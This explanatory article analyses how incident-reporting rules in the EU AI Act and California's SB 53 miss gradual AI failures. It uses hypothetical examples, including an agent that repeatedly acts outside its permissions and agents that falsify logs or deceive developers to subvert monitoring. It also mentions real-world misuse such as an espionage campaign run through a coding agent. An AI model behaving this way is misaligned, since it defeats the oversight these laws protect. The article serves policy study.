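# Event-based incident triggers in AI regulation and the gradual failures they miss

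## What is an incident trigger, and how can a failure avoid setting one off?

An incident trigger, or event trigger, is a legal rule that requires a company to report to a public body when a defined event occurs. Such rules have covered makers of dangerous products for decades. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board collects reports of aircraft incidents, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration collects reports of vehicle defects, and two health agencies jointly run a system for reports of bad reactions after vaccination. Similar rules for artificial intelligence are recent. The European Union included a reporting duty in its 2024 AI Act, California did the same in a 2025 statute, SB 53, and New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws.

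Nearly all of these duties begin only after something harmful has happened. That works for a crash or a poisoning, but less well for a failure that builds up over thousands of small steps, which is one way people could lose control of AI systems.

### Why regulators want reports

The company that runs an AI system usually learns of its failures first, and often alone. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, call this "detection asymmetry". The company can see a dangerous event in its own records but has the least reason to publicise it, while the people who could judge the harm never see the event. A legal duty to report requires the company to share that information with them.

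The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives four purposes for the EU reporting duty on "high-risk" systems, meaning AI in uses such as medical devices, hiring and credit scoring. Reports are meant to warn authorities early of harmful patterns, make companies accountable, allow quick correction and build public trust. To find a pattern, authorities have to combine many reports, because a single report cannot contain one.

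In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which California's governor requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) put the most weight on learning. They argue that a regulator that collects reports of harm need not list in advance every way a system might cause it. Testing before release cannot replace these reports. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out that tests check for anticipated failures, but people also attack and use systems in ways nobody anticipated.

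### The five pieces of a trigger

An incident trigger has five parts, and it requires a report only when a failure meets all five.

An incident trigger requires an event. Under the EU AI Act, the event is an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system, which the European Commission interprets broadly to include misclassifications, marked drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour.

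Most such events never reach a regulator, because the law also sets a severity threshold, the amount or kind of harm an event must cause before it is reportable. The EU threshold lists kinds of harm, such as death or serious damage to health. One branch of California's threshold requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The European Commission says the EU threshold has a "filtering function", because without it authorities would receive many reports that require no action.

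The causal link is the connection that a law requires between the AI system and the harm. Under the Commission's test, the link exists if the harm, in the form it took, would probably not have occurred without the malfunction. Indirect causes count. If an AI system misreads a medical scan and the patient is harmed because a doctor relied on the reading, the link holds even though a human made the final decision.

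Someone must also have a duty to report the incident. In the EU this is mainly the provider, the company that develops the system or places it on the market. In California it is the frontier developer, a company that has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A hospital or other organisation that uses a high-risk system in the EU has a lesser duty to inform the provider and the authorities of any serious incident it identifies. Patients and outside researchers have none of these duties, though they may know just as much about a failure.

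The last element is the reporting clock, the deadline that starts when the responsible company learns of the event. For high-risk systems in the EU, the deadline is 15 days in ordinary cases, 10 days after a death and 2 days after a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. These deadlines have little practical force yet, since the main obligations for high-risk systems start in December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. Europe's cybersecurity law already has a similar deadline. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had 24 hours from learning of a severe security incident in their products to send a first warning, according to Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe*. Under both laws, the clock never starts if the company doesn't recognise that a reportable event has happened.

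### Sudden and gradual failures

A near miss is an event that could have caused reportable harm but did not. Sidhu and colleagues found that existing definitions differ on whether a near miss counts as an incident. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, includes near misses, while the EU AI Act covers only harm that has happened. California's law has one clause that applies without any harm, when a model deceives its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. Airlines and other mature industries systematically collect reports of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system that does so for AI.

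Exposure is how much opportunity for harm there is, for example the number of users, tasks or deployments. An indicator is a quantity that somebody measures repeatedly in the same way, so that others can see how it changes over time. Companies that test self-driving cars in California must report their collisions, and the state also has figures for the miles they drive, so anyone can calculate collisions per mile, an indicator that accounts for exposure. Most AI products have no exposure figure comparable to miles driven. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that without one, a rise in incident reports may mean that the systems have become more dangerous per use, that people are using them more, or that journalists are paying more attention, and the raw count doesn't show which.

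Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system, or the processes they have handed to such systems. It can happen quickly, or it can be a gradual failure, a harmful change that builds up through many small steps, none of which is a disaster by itself.

The misread scan is a sudden failure. It has a date, a patient, a system and a manufacturer, and an investigator can work back from the injury to the error. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) illustrate a gradual failure with a hypothetical person who keeps asking a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each answer is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules, so a reviewer who read any one of them would find nothing wrong. Over many sessions, though, the chatbot learns which explanations the person accepts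 and keeps confirming the same account, until other explanations become hard to consider. Li and colleagues also warn against treating every change in a user as damage, since people often ask for advice in order to change.

Existing rules handle the first kind better. Gomez and colleagues built an eight-step procedure for deciding when an AI incident needs international attention and applied it to ten cases. It worked reliably where the harm had a clear beginning, was severe in itself and had a traceable AI cause. One such case was an espionage campaign in which a Chinese-linked group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against critical infrastructure in several countries. The procedure was much less reliable for harms that accumulated. Ten cases scored by the procedure's designers are weak evidence of how often a trigger would fail, but they do show where it fails.

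Researchers' own records are also biased toward single events. According to *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), the two incident databases the study used define an incident as a single event, and one specifies that it must be "sudden". Cumulative harm is therefore scarce in the data people might use to argue for a different rule.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a company sells an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own with software tools, for instance by editing files or changing settings. The agent handles 10 million tasks a month. It steps outside its permissions in 2 tasks per million, or 20 times a month, perhaps by opening a folder that its user had blocked. Staff undo each act within minutes, and nobody gets hurt. Use of the product doubles every quarter.

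| | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks a month | 10 million | 160 million | 2.56 billion |
| Acts outside permissions a month | 20 | 320 | 5,120 |
| Acts per million tasks | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Staff hours to review them, at one hour each | 20 | 320 | 5,120 |
| Average wait for an act that nobody can undo in time, if 1 in 100,000 is of that kind | 417 years | 26 years | 20 months |
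| Events causing injury or serious damage | None | None | None |

The agent is as reliable as it was on the first day, and customers get 256 times as much work out of it, so one could reasonably doubt that anything has failed. But at the start, one employee could look into every act in half a week. Two years later, the same care would take about 32 full-time staff, and if the company has not hired them, it is no longer checking every act as carefully. An accident was once a remote possibility and is now likely within a couple of years, even if use stops growing. None of this requires the company to send a harm-based report, for a separate reason under each part of the trigger.

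The event piece fails because no date marks the start. Over the two years the agent commits some 19,600 of these acts. Sidhu and colleagues list as an unsolved problem whether repeats of one failure count as one incident or many. Neither answer helps here, because each act is trivial on its own and the combined incident has no first or last day. Gomez and colleagues call this kind of harm a "standing condition". Their real example is OpenAI's disclosure that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. That figure does not establish that the chatbot caused any of it, and there is no earlier measurement to compare it with. No incident report would have produced it.

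No single act is severe, so the threshold excludes all 5,120. The closest real parallel that Gomez and colleagues offer is the flood of sexualised fake images that users made with Grok, xAI's chatbot, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. They rate one image at 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale and the whole mass at 4 or 5. Their scoring is not quite consistent, since they report elsewhere that the case never reached 4 in any single category of harm, only 3 in several at once. The inconsistency illustrates the difficulty, since nobody has settled how to add small harms together.

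Establishing a causal link requires a concrete harm that an investigator can trace back to its cause. The example has only growth, which has many causes: the agent's small constant flaw, the sales team, customers who grant wider permissions, and managers who let reviews lapse. Removing any one would leave the others in place. Gomez and colleagues met the same obstacle with chatbots and fake images, and judged that the question "would this harm have occurred but for the AI?" cannot be answered for any individual interaction. With chatbots, the influence can also run both ways. Loneliness may lead a person to use an assistant, as Li and colleagues observe, and the person may become lonelier while using it.

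In this simple version, one company sees every act. If eight companies instead sold similar agents to thousands of customers, each seller would see about 640 acts a month, each customer would see a handful, and no one would see the total. This is closer to reality, since Sidhu and colleagues find that the signs of failure are scattered among developers, cloud providers and the firms that build on their models. Automatic monitoring does not solve the problem. They cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitoring software, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

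Finally, the clock never starts, because staff compare each month with the one before, so the baseline keeps moving. They see a rise of about 26%, in line with sales. An internal alarm that goes off when acts more than double in a quarter is never triggered, and neither is an alarm on acts per million tasks. Only a comparison with the first month would reveal the 256-fold increase, and nobody has a legal reason to make it.

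### Why lawmakers choose events all the same

Lawmakers have good reasons to build rules around events. A death or a stolen file is usually easy to describe, and an inspector can confirm it from hospital records or server logs. The court case is also simple, because a prosecutor has to show that the event occurred and that the company knew about it and missed the deadline. To enforce a rule about worsening trends, a prosecutor would first have to defend the choice of measurement, the counting method and the baseline, and the company could contest all of them.

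Cost also favors event-based rules. Bommasani and colleagues note that firms under such rules pay for reporting only when an event occurs, and that agencies can wait for reports instead of watching every company. Reporting is still expensive. They cite an estimate in the billions of dollars for ten years of mandatory cyber-incident reports to one US agency, but think the benefits probably far exceed the cost. They advise starting with a tightly defined set of harms, because broad criteria in other fields have risked "drowning signal in noise", then reviewing the reports in aggregate and widening the criteria where needed.

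Gomez and colleagues, who criticize the present rules, also argue that if harm is continuous, a rule that fires whenever harm is present will fire constantly, and officials will learn to ignore it.

These arguments are weaker for events that are hard to define, such as breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, which the EU includes in its list of serious harms. Gomez and colleagues object that to test for such breaches, a developer would have to map every relevant obligation, decide what would breach each one and find signs of a breach in its own data. Bommasani and colleagues also concede that most risks vary continuously, while thresholds are sharp cutoffs.

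Their remedy of starting narrow and learning from the reports works only if reports arrive. If the law made every unauthorised act reportable, the hypothetical agent alone would generate 5,120 reports a month, about 170 a day, nearly all about something staff had already put right. Under a threshold of serious harm it would generate none, so the authority would have no reports from which to notice that the threshold is in the wrong place.

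## What must be reported under the EU AI Act?

Article 3(49) of the AI Act sets the EU's threshold of serious harm by defining a "serious incident". Two reporting duties rely on this definition. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. This duty has no practical effect yet, because the EU has postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots and agents, to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for such models. This duty already applies.

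### The definition of a serious incident

A serious incident is an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of four outcomes:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid;
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
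- serious harm to property or the environment.

The threshold for reporting depends on the outcome. A disruption of infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible, so a blackout that engineers fix overnight would probably not have to be reported unless someone died as a result. A breach of fundamental-rights law does not have to be serious, so on a literal reading, a single breach against one person must be reported.

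The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague and that industry has criticised this. The Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 tries to clarify them. Because its definition of "incident or malfunctioning" is so broad, whether an event must be reported depends almost entirely on the four outcomes. Under the draft, serious harm to health includes injuries that threaten life, require a hospital stay or leave lasting impairment.

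The Commission's draft guidance in effect adds a severity test for fundamental rights that the Act does not contain. As A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) explains, only significant interference with rights on a large scale would be reportable. The draft's examples are a recruitment tool that discriminates, a credit-scoring system that excludes certain groups, and a biometric system that often misidentifies people of particular ethnic backgrounds. In each case, the system repeats an error across many people, so the draft does allow for harm that builds up from small decisions.

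### The duty for high-risk systems

The provider must report the incident to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices product safety, in each member state where the incident occurred. It must report immediately after establishing a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. In ordinary cases, the report is due no later than 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident. A provider that is still investigating on the fifteenth day must still report, but it may send an incomplete report and finish it later.

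A death must be reported within 10 days, and a suspected causal link is enough to require a report. The two-day limit for disrupted infrastructure also applies to a "widespread infringement", which Article 3(61) defines as a breach of EU law protecting individuals that harms, or is likely to harm, people's collective interests across several member states.

The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must notify the Commission of every serious incident, whether or not it acts. A company that fails to comply can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its turnover, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance*.

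Other EU laws already require reports of some of the same harms, so Article 73 has exceptions. Under Article 73, providers of AI in medical devices, and of certain other systems covered by equivalent duties elsewhere, have to report only breaches of fundamental rights. A medical-device provider would normally report an injury from a misread scan under medical-device law instead.

### What the 2026 delay did to this duty

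Formally, Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, the date still shown in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the provision, *Article 73*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change the text of Article 73. It postponed sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* sets out, whereas Article 73 is in Chapter IX.

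Even so, the delay almost certainly postpones reporting too. Article 73 applies only to providers of high-risk systems, and the article that determines which systems are high-risk is in the postponed part of Chapter III. Until that article applies, nobody is legally the provider of a high-risk system. The law firm Pinsent Masons, writing before the Omnibus became law, also listed incident reporting among the delayed rules. The December 2027 date applies to stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring and credit scoring, and the August 2028 date applies to AI built into regulated products.

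Older systems may stay exempt from reporting for longer. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a stand-alone system that is already on the market by December 2027 falls under the high-risk rules only if its provider substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems that public authorities use must comply by August 2030 even if they are not modified. The Act's transitional article exempts older systems from the regulation as a whole, which appears to include Article 73. A company that first sold a hiring tool in 2026 could therefore expand to thousands of employers without any duty to report, as long as the tool's design stayed the same, because adding customers does not count as a modification. Many AI products change often enough to lose the exemption, but companies and authorities will have to argue about which update ends it.

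The delay also gives the European Commission time to finish its guidance. The Act required guidance by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft, on 26 September 2025, and took comments until 7 November. Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026. The Commission does not appear to have published one by October 2026, so companies have only the draft to work from. Spain's AI supervisor has already issued its own guide to reporting serious incidents, which Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides To Support Compliance* describes.

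Many countries also lacked an authority to send reports to. Forkast, a news site, reported that nine of the 27 member states had fully designated their authorities by June 2026. The Omnibus moves some of the work to the EU's AI Office. When one company or corporate group makes both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it, its reports will mostly go to that office, which must pass the relevant information to a national authority.

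### The duty for general-purpose models

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model whose training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Their providers must keep track of, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". The National Law Review notes that the Omnibus did not postpone this duty. The Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

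Article 55 has no deadline in days. The Code of Practice, the voluntary code through which providers can show compliance, supplies them in its Commitment 9. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists deadlines of 2, 5, 10 and 15 days, depending on the outcome:

| Outcome | In Article 3(49)? | High-risk systems (Article 73) | General-purpose models (Code) |
|---|---|---|---|
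| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | No | 2 days | Not listed |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | No | Not listed | 5 days |
| Death | Yes | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | Yes | 15 days | 15 days |
| Breach of fundamental-rights law | Yes | 15 days | 15 days |

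Until an incident is resolved, a company that has signed the Code sends an updated report every four weeks, then a final one within 60 days of the resolution. For a company that has not signed, the only deadline is "without undue delay", and the company can dispute what that means.

The Code's main addition is a five-day deadline for reporting breaches such as the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever copies the weights has the model, but the theft might not harm anybody for months, and Article 3(49) does not list it. Article 55 requires reports only of serious incidents, so a company could argue that a breach without a listed outcome never starts the five days. Widespread infringements raise the same difficulty under Article 73, because the two-day limit governs "the report referred to in paragraph 1", and paragraph 1 requires reports only of serious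 incidents. A&O Shearman treats widespread infringements as reportable in their own right, which is probably what the legislators meant. In both cases, though, the rules set a deadline without clearly requiring a report.

Companies may put several similar incidents in one report if they meet the deadline for the earliest. This reduces paperwork when serious incidents recur. Each incident must be serious on its own, so a series of minor ones does not qualify.

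Three of the Code's measures also cover near misses, which the Act does not mention, according to Hennis (2026) in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. A near miss can oblige a company to reassess its safety framework or update the report that describes its model's risks, and near misses also inform the company's search for new systemic risks. None of these measures requires a company to report a near miss as an incident.

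### How far the definition reaches slow harm

The definition extends furthest through fundamental-rights law, because unequal treatment is often visible only in a pattern. In a hypothetical example, 500 employers use the same program to screen job applicants, and each receives 400 applications over two years. One applicant in ten belongs to an ethnic minority. The program passes 27% of the minority applicants and 30% of the others to an interview, though the two groups are equally qualified.

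Over the two years, about 600 people lose an interview. None of them can show that they are among the 600, and the employers cannot see the problem either. Even if the program were fair, an employer with 40 minority applicants would find a gap that large by chance about two times in three. The program's seller, with all the applications in one place, would have strong evidence of the problem after about three months.

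This harm could meet the definition without any death or accident. EU law prohibits a neutral-looking practice that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage unless the practice has an objective justification, so the unequal pass rate can itself be the infringement. It does not matter that the employers make the final decisions, just as it did not matter that a doctor did in the example of the misread scan. The draft guidance requires large scale and excludes isolated cases, so the case for reporting this harm gets stronger as it grows.

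But this depends on the seller looking for bias. The Omnibus gives companies wider permission to process data on ethnicity to detect bias, but Orrick notes that it doesn't require them to. If the seller never runs the comparison, the 15-day reporting period never starts. If it does, it must still judge whether 600 lost interviews are "significant" and whether the employers have a justification. Article 72 separately requires the seller to monitor high-risk systems after sale, which may lead it to run the comparison.

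Slow harm that produces no listed outcome is not reportable, however long it lasts. The word "indirectly" allows an investigator to trace a death back through a long chain of causes, perhaps including years of careless supervision, but there must be a death. In the earlier example, staff could no longer check the agent's growing number of unauthorised acts, but no listed outcome followed. The poor supervision is itself hard to count as the outcome, even though the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and exists partly to protect fundamental rights. If it counted, nearly any failure to comply with the Act would be reportable, which the draft's severity test seems designed to prevent. The definition also requires the AI system's malfunction to lead to the breach, whereas here the breach arose because the staff fell behind.

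Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, object that the draft guidance assumes one system, one occurrence and one line of cause and effect. They cite petrol stations in Germany, where pricing algorithms reacted to each other and prices rose without explicit coordination. They want the final guidance to recognise that unexpected behaviour can come from interactions between systems. Their criticism of the causal test is sound, but they overstate the assumption of one occurrence, since the draft's discrimination examples involve repeated errors.

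Their amendment would not make the fuel prices reportable either. The Act does not class retail pricing as a high-risk use, and higher prices are not obviously serious harm to property. Another of their cases, the 2010 "Flash Crash", involved many systems but was sudden. Automated trading wiped nearly a trillion dollars off share prices within minutes.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, has a definition better suited to gradual failures than the EU's. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) describes an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" that results in harm, even indirectly, because of how somebody built or used one or several AI systems, or because the systems malfunctioned. A gradual failure can count as a circumstance or a series of events, several companies' systems can contribute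 to it, and none of them has to malfunction. The harms it covers resemble the EU's but need not be serious, since the OECD has a separate category for serious incidents.

Even the OECD's broader definition of an AI incident requires harm. The OECD uses a separate term, "AI hazard", for situations that could plausibly lead to an incident, and the agent with too few reviewers would fit it well. The OECD can define these terms broadly because they help governments count and compare incidents and don't require companies to report anything. The Commission wants its reporting system to align with the OECD's work, but alignment cannot add a series of events to the definition in Article 3(49) or remove the need for a listed outcome.

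The AI Act's category of "widespread infringement" comes closest to covering a pattern rather than a single event. Under one of its two tests, the same operator must be committing breaches with common features, such as the same unlawful practice, in at least three member states at once. Likely harm is enough, so the authorities could learn of the infringement before it does damage. But a practice that worsened over ten years inside one country would fail this test, because the test measures how far a practice has spread across borders at one time. The practice must also be illegal, and a gradual loss of human control may involve nothing illegal.

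### Reports that companies have filed

Nobody has had to report an incident involving a high-risk system yet, and no such report is publicly known. The Commission has confirmed one report for general-purpose models. On 7 September 2026, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that OpenAI had sent an incident report about DseWiki, a German site for programmers that thousands of OpenAI's agents had used as a message board between May and July. According to Swissinfo's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web*, Regnier declined to say when the report had arrived. Its contents are not public. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* calls it the first serious incident report since enforcement began.

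OpenAI may not have been required to file the report. Hennis checks the four outcomes and finds no death, no disruption of infrastructure, no known breach of fundamental-rights law and, since the wiki was dormant, hardly any serious harm to property. He suggests that the company reported anyway because it had just conceded that its disclosure practices needed to expand. The Code also makes it easier to report when in doubt, because its signatories, including OpenAI, recognise that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". Neither reason would make a company report if it preferred to stay silent.

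Bastians and Herbosch (2026) report in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI also told the AI Office about the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They consider that incident reportable but warn that future ones may not be. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI sent no formal report about a later security incident known as "RubyGems", though the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. The article notes that the law does not make clear how severe an incident must be to require one.

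Stegmüller reports in *Hugging-Face-Hack* that the Commission had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI providers by 1 September, and that the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of their testing incidents. Such requests do not depend on Article 3(49), but officials have to know enough about a problem to ask about it.

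## What must be reported in California, New York and Illinois?

In California, a single death must be reported only if it results from unauthorised access to a model's weights or from a loss of control over the model. The EU's rule is broader and can require a report if an AI system's malfunction led to a death, even indirectly. California's rule comes from SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which has applied since January 2026. New York and Illinois have copied SB 53's definitions almost word for word into laws that take effect on 1 January 2027.

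### The four critical safety incidents

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to tell Cal OES, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, about any "critical safety incident" involving one of its frontier models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds:

- Weights: unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised modification or removal of them, results in death or bodily injury.
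- Catastrophe: a catastrophic risk materialises and harm results.
- Loss of control: a loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- Deception: a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

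Only the deception clause can require a report before anyone has suffered harm.

Under the weights clause, a developer that discovers a theft doesn't have to report it until the theft has injured someone, whereas a signatory of the EU's Code of Practice must report it within five days. Once there is an injury, the developer has to connect it to its own weights, which is difficult if the thief runs the copy on private machines. The clause also covers modification, so it would apply to an employee who secretly trained a hidden instruction into a model, but again only after an injury.

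A single minor injury is enough to meet the harm threshold in the loss-of-control clause, but SB 53 does not define "loss of control". A model that ignores a shutdown command and hurts someone would presumably qualify. A model that staff could still switch off but have stopped checking would fit less clearly. The clause does not cover property damage. If an uncontrolled agent destroyed records worth $900 million without injuring anyone, neither this clause nor the catastrophe clause would apply.

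### What counts as a catastrophe

The catastrophe clause depends on SB 53's definition of "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also be doing one of three things:

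- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 excludes risks that come from information the model repeats if it is available in similar form elsewhere, from lawful activity of the federal government, or from other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. It also does not count a fall in the value of a company's shares as property damage.

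Suppose a man uses a chatbot's expert advice to make a nerve agent and kills or seriously injures 40 people. The catastrophe clause does not apply, because 40 is below the threshold. The loss-of-control clause does not apply either, because the chatbot did what its user wanted, and nobody accessed or altered the weights. The developer therefore has no duty to report the attack to Cal OES, though it would if there had been 51 victims. Even an attack capable of killing hundreds is not reportable if it kills ten. An official could object that the clause refers only to "harm", but SB 53 defines the risk as one of more than 50 casualties, and ten deaths do not make that risk materialise.

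The listed causes also exclude some very large losses. If a criminal gang directs a model through each stage of a cyberattack that costs $5 billion, the attack is probably not on the list, because a human is supervising the model. A developer that took this position would mainly have to answer the argument that a model is "evading the control" of its developer when a criminal has tricked it past its safeguards.

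The single-incident requirement matters most for gradual failures. In another hypothetical case, an unsupervised agent commits 3,000 thefts of $500,000 each over two years. The total loss of $1.5 billion is well over the threshold, but no single theft comes near it. SB 53 does not define "single incident", so a prosecutor could argue that all thefts caused by one flaw in one model are one incident. The developer would have the better argument, because the bill's July 2025 draft also covered a "scheme, or course of conduct" and the final text does not.

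A list of causes also covers only the kinds of harm that legislators predicted in 2025. It therefore gives up the advantage that Bommasani and colleagues, whose report SB 53 was meant to implement, saw in incident reporting, which is that it can reveal unforeseen harms.

### What the deception clause excludes

Cal OES can get a warning before a disaster under the deception clause, but each of the clause's qualifiers excludes some events that might seem to warrant one.

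The clause requires "deceptive techniques", so it doesn't cover a model that breaks rules openly. The agent in the first section's example opened blocked folders without hiding it, so none of its acts would count, however many there were. The clause also doesn't apply when a model goes unnoticed only because the developer's staff cannot keep up.

Deception is reportable only if the model deceives the frontier developer. Many agents work for customers, who do much of the supervising themselves. If an agent falsifies the activity log that a hospital uses to check the agent's work, the developer has nothing to report unless the same act also defeats the developer's own monitoring.

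The deception must also be an attempt to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. An agent that falsely claims to have run a test has misled its developer, but perhaps only to finish the task. SB 53 has no standard for determining what a model is trying to do. An investigator would have to infer it from the developer's records of the model's behaviour and any record of its reasoning, which the developer also holds.

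The exception for evaluations is sensible because developers deliberately provoke deception to find out whether a model is capable of it, and a duty to report every time they succeed would discourage them from looking. The exception covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", so it does not apply if a model deceives its testers while they are measuring something else, such as its skill at hacking.

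The last qualifier, "materially increased catastrophic risk", is the hardest to satisfy. It incorporates the whole definition of catastrophic risk, including the 50-casualty threshold, the single-incident requirement and the listed causes. The developer must judge how much more likely such an event has become, and SB 53 sets no baseline for the comparison. Suppose a developer puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe from its model at 1 in 10,000, and each deception it discovers raises that estimate by 2%. Each rise looks immaterial, but after 100 discoveries the estimate is about seven times as high, roughly 1 in 1,400. No developer can estimate such a chance so precisely, which makes it even easier to treat each rise as immaterial.

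The clause's wording does allow a broader reading. The other three kinds of incident are harms or losses that happen, whereas this one is "a frontier model that uses deceptive techniques". Those words fit a model that habitually deceives its developer at least as well as one that does so once. Cal OES could therefore treat 100 small deceptions as one reportable incident if together they showed a material increase in risk. This clause leaves more room for gradual failures than any other in SB 53, though someone at the company would first have to add up the deceptions.

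### Deadlines, penalties and confidentiality

A developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The 24-hour duty applies only to an event that already qualifies as a critical safety incident. If a developer learns that a thief plans to use stolen weights in an attack next week, SB 53 sets no reporting deadline, because the theft has not injured anyone yet. Other laws may require a warning, and a responsible company would give one anyway.

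The report gives the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. A company that learns more later may amend its report but, unlike a signatory of the EU's Code of Practice, does not have to. Members of the public can also report incidents. Cal OES must review developers' reports and may review the public's.

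A large frontier developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can seek. A developer is large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, so the maximum for one violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue, compared with 3% under the EU's rules for general-purpose models. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

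California exempts the reports from its public records law because, according to the legislature, they may contain information that could endanger the public or hamper the response to an incident. Cal OES may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. From January 2027 it must also produce a yearly summary with anonymised totals, leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. Outsiders will therefore have few ways to tell whether a year without reports means that nothing happened, that companies did not report incidents, or that the events fell below the threshold.

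SB 53 protects employees who raise an alarm in some cases where their employer has no duty to report. Staff responsible for managing these risks are protected if they tell the Attorney General or a federal authority about a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, even before any harm occurs. The part of the law that protects them also defines a critical safety incident more broadly than the reporting rules do, so weight theft that causes only property damage counts. This wider definition helps determine which employees are protected but does not add to what the company must report.

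### How the triggers narrowed

SB 53 followed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed after the 2024 session. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the July 2025 draft, SB 1047 would have required developers to have safety protocols and the ability to shut a model down. It would also have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. In his veto message, Newsom agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" but wanted rules based on evidence about where AI was heading.

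SB 53 dropped the prohibition and relied on disclosure instead, so the wording of the reporting duty mattered more. The duty in the July draft was much broader than the one the legislature passed two months later.

| | July 2025 draft | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to weights | Reportable without any harm | Only if death or bodily injury results |
| Loss of control | Death, bodily injury, or damage to money or property | Death or bodily injury |
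| Deception of the developer | No need to show added risk | Only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Casualties in a catastrophe | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| How harm adds up | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
| Cyberattacks | The model conducts or assists in one | The model conducts one with no meaningful human oversight |

The July text would have required a developer to report stolen weights within 15 days of discovering the theft. The 3,000 thefts could have counted together as a scheme, and the list of causes would have covered the gang's $5 billion cyberattack.

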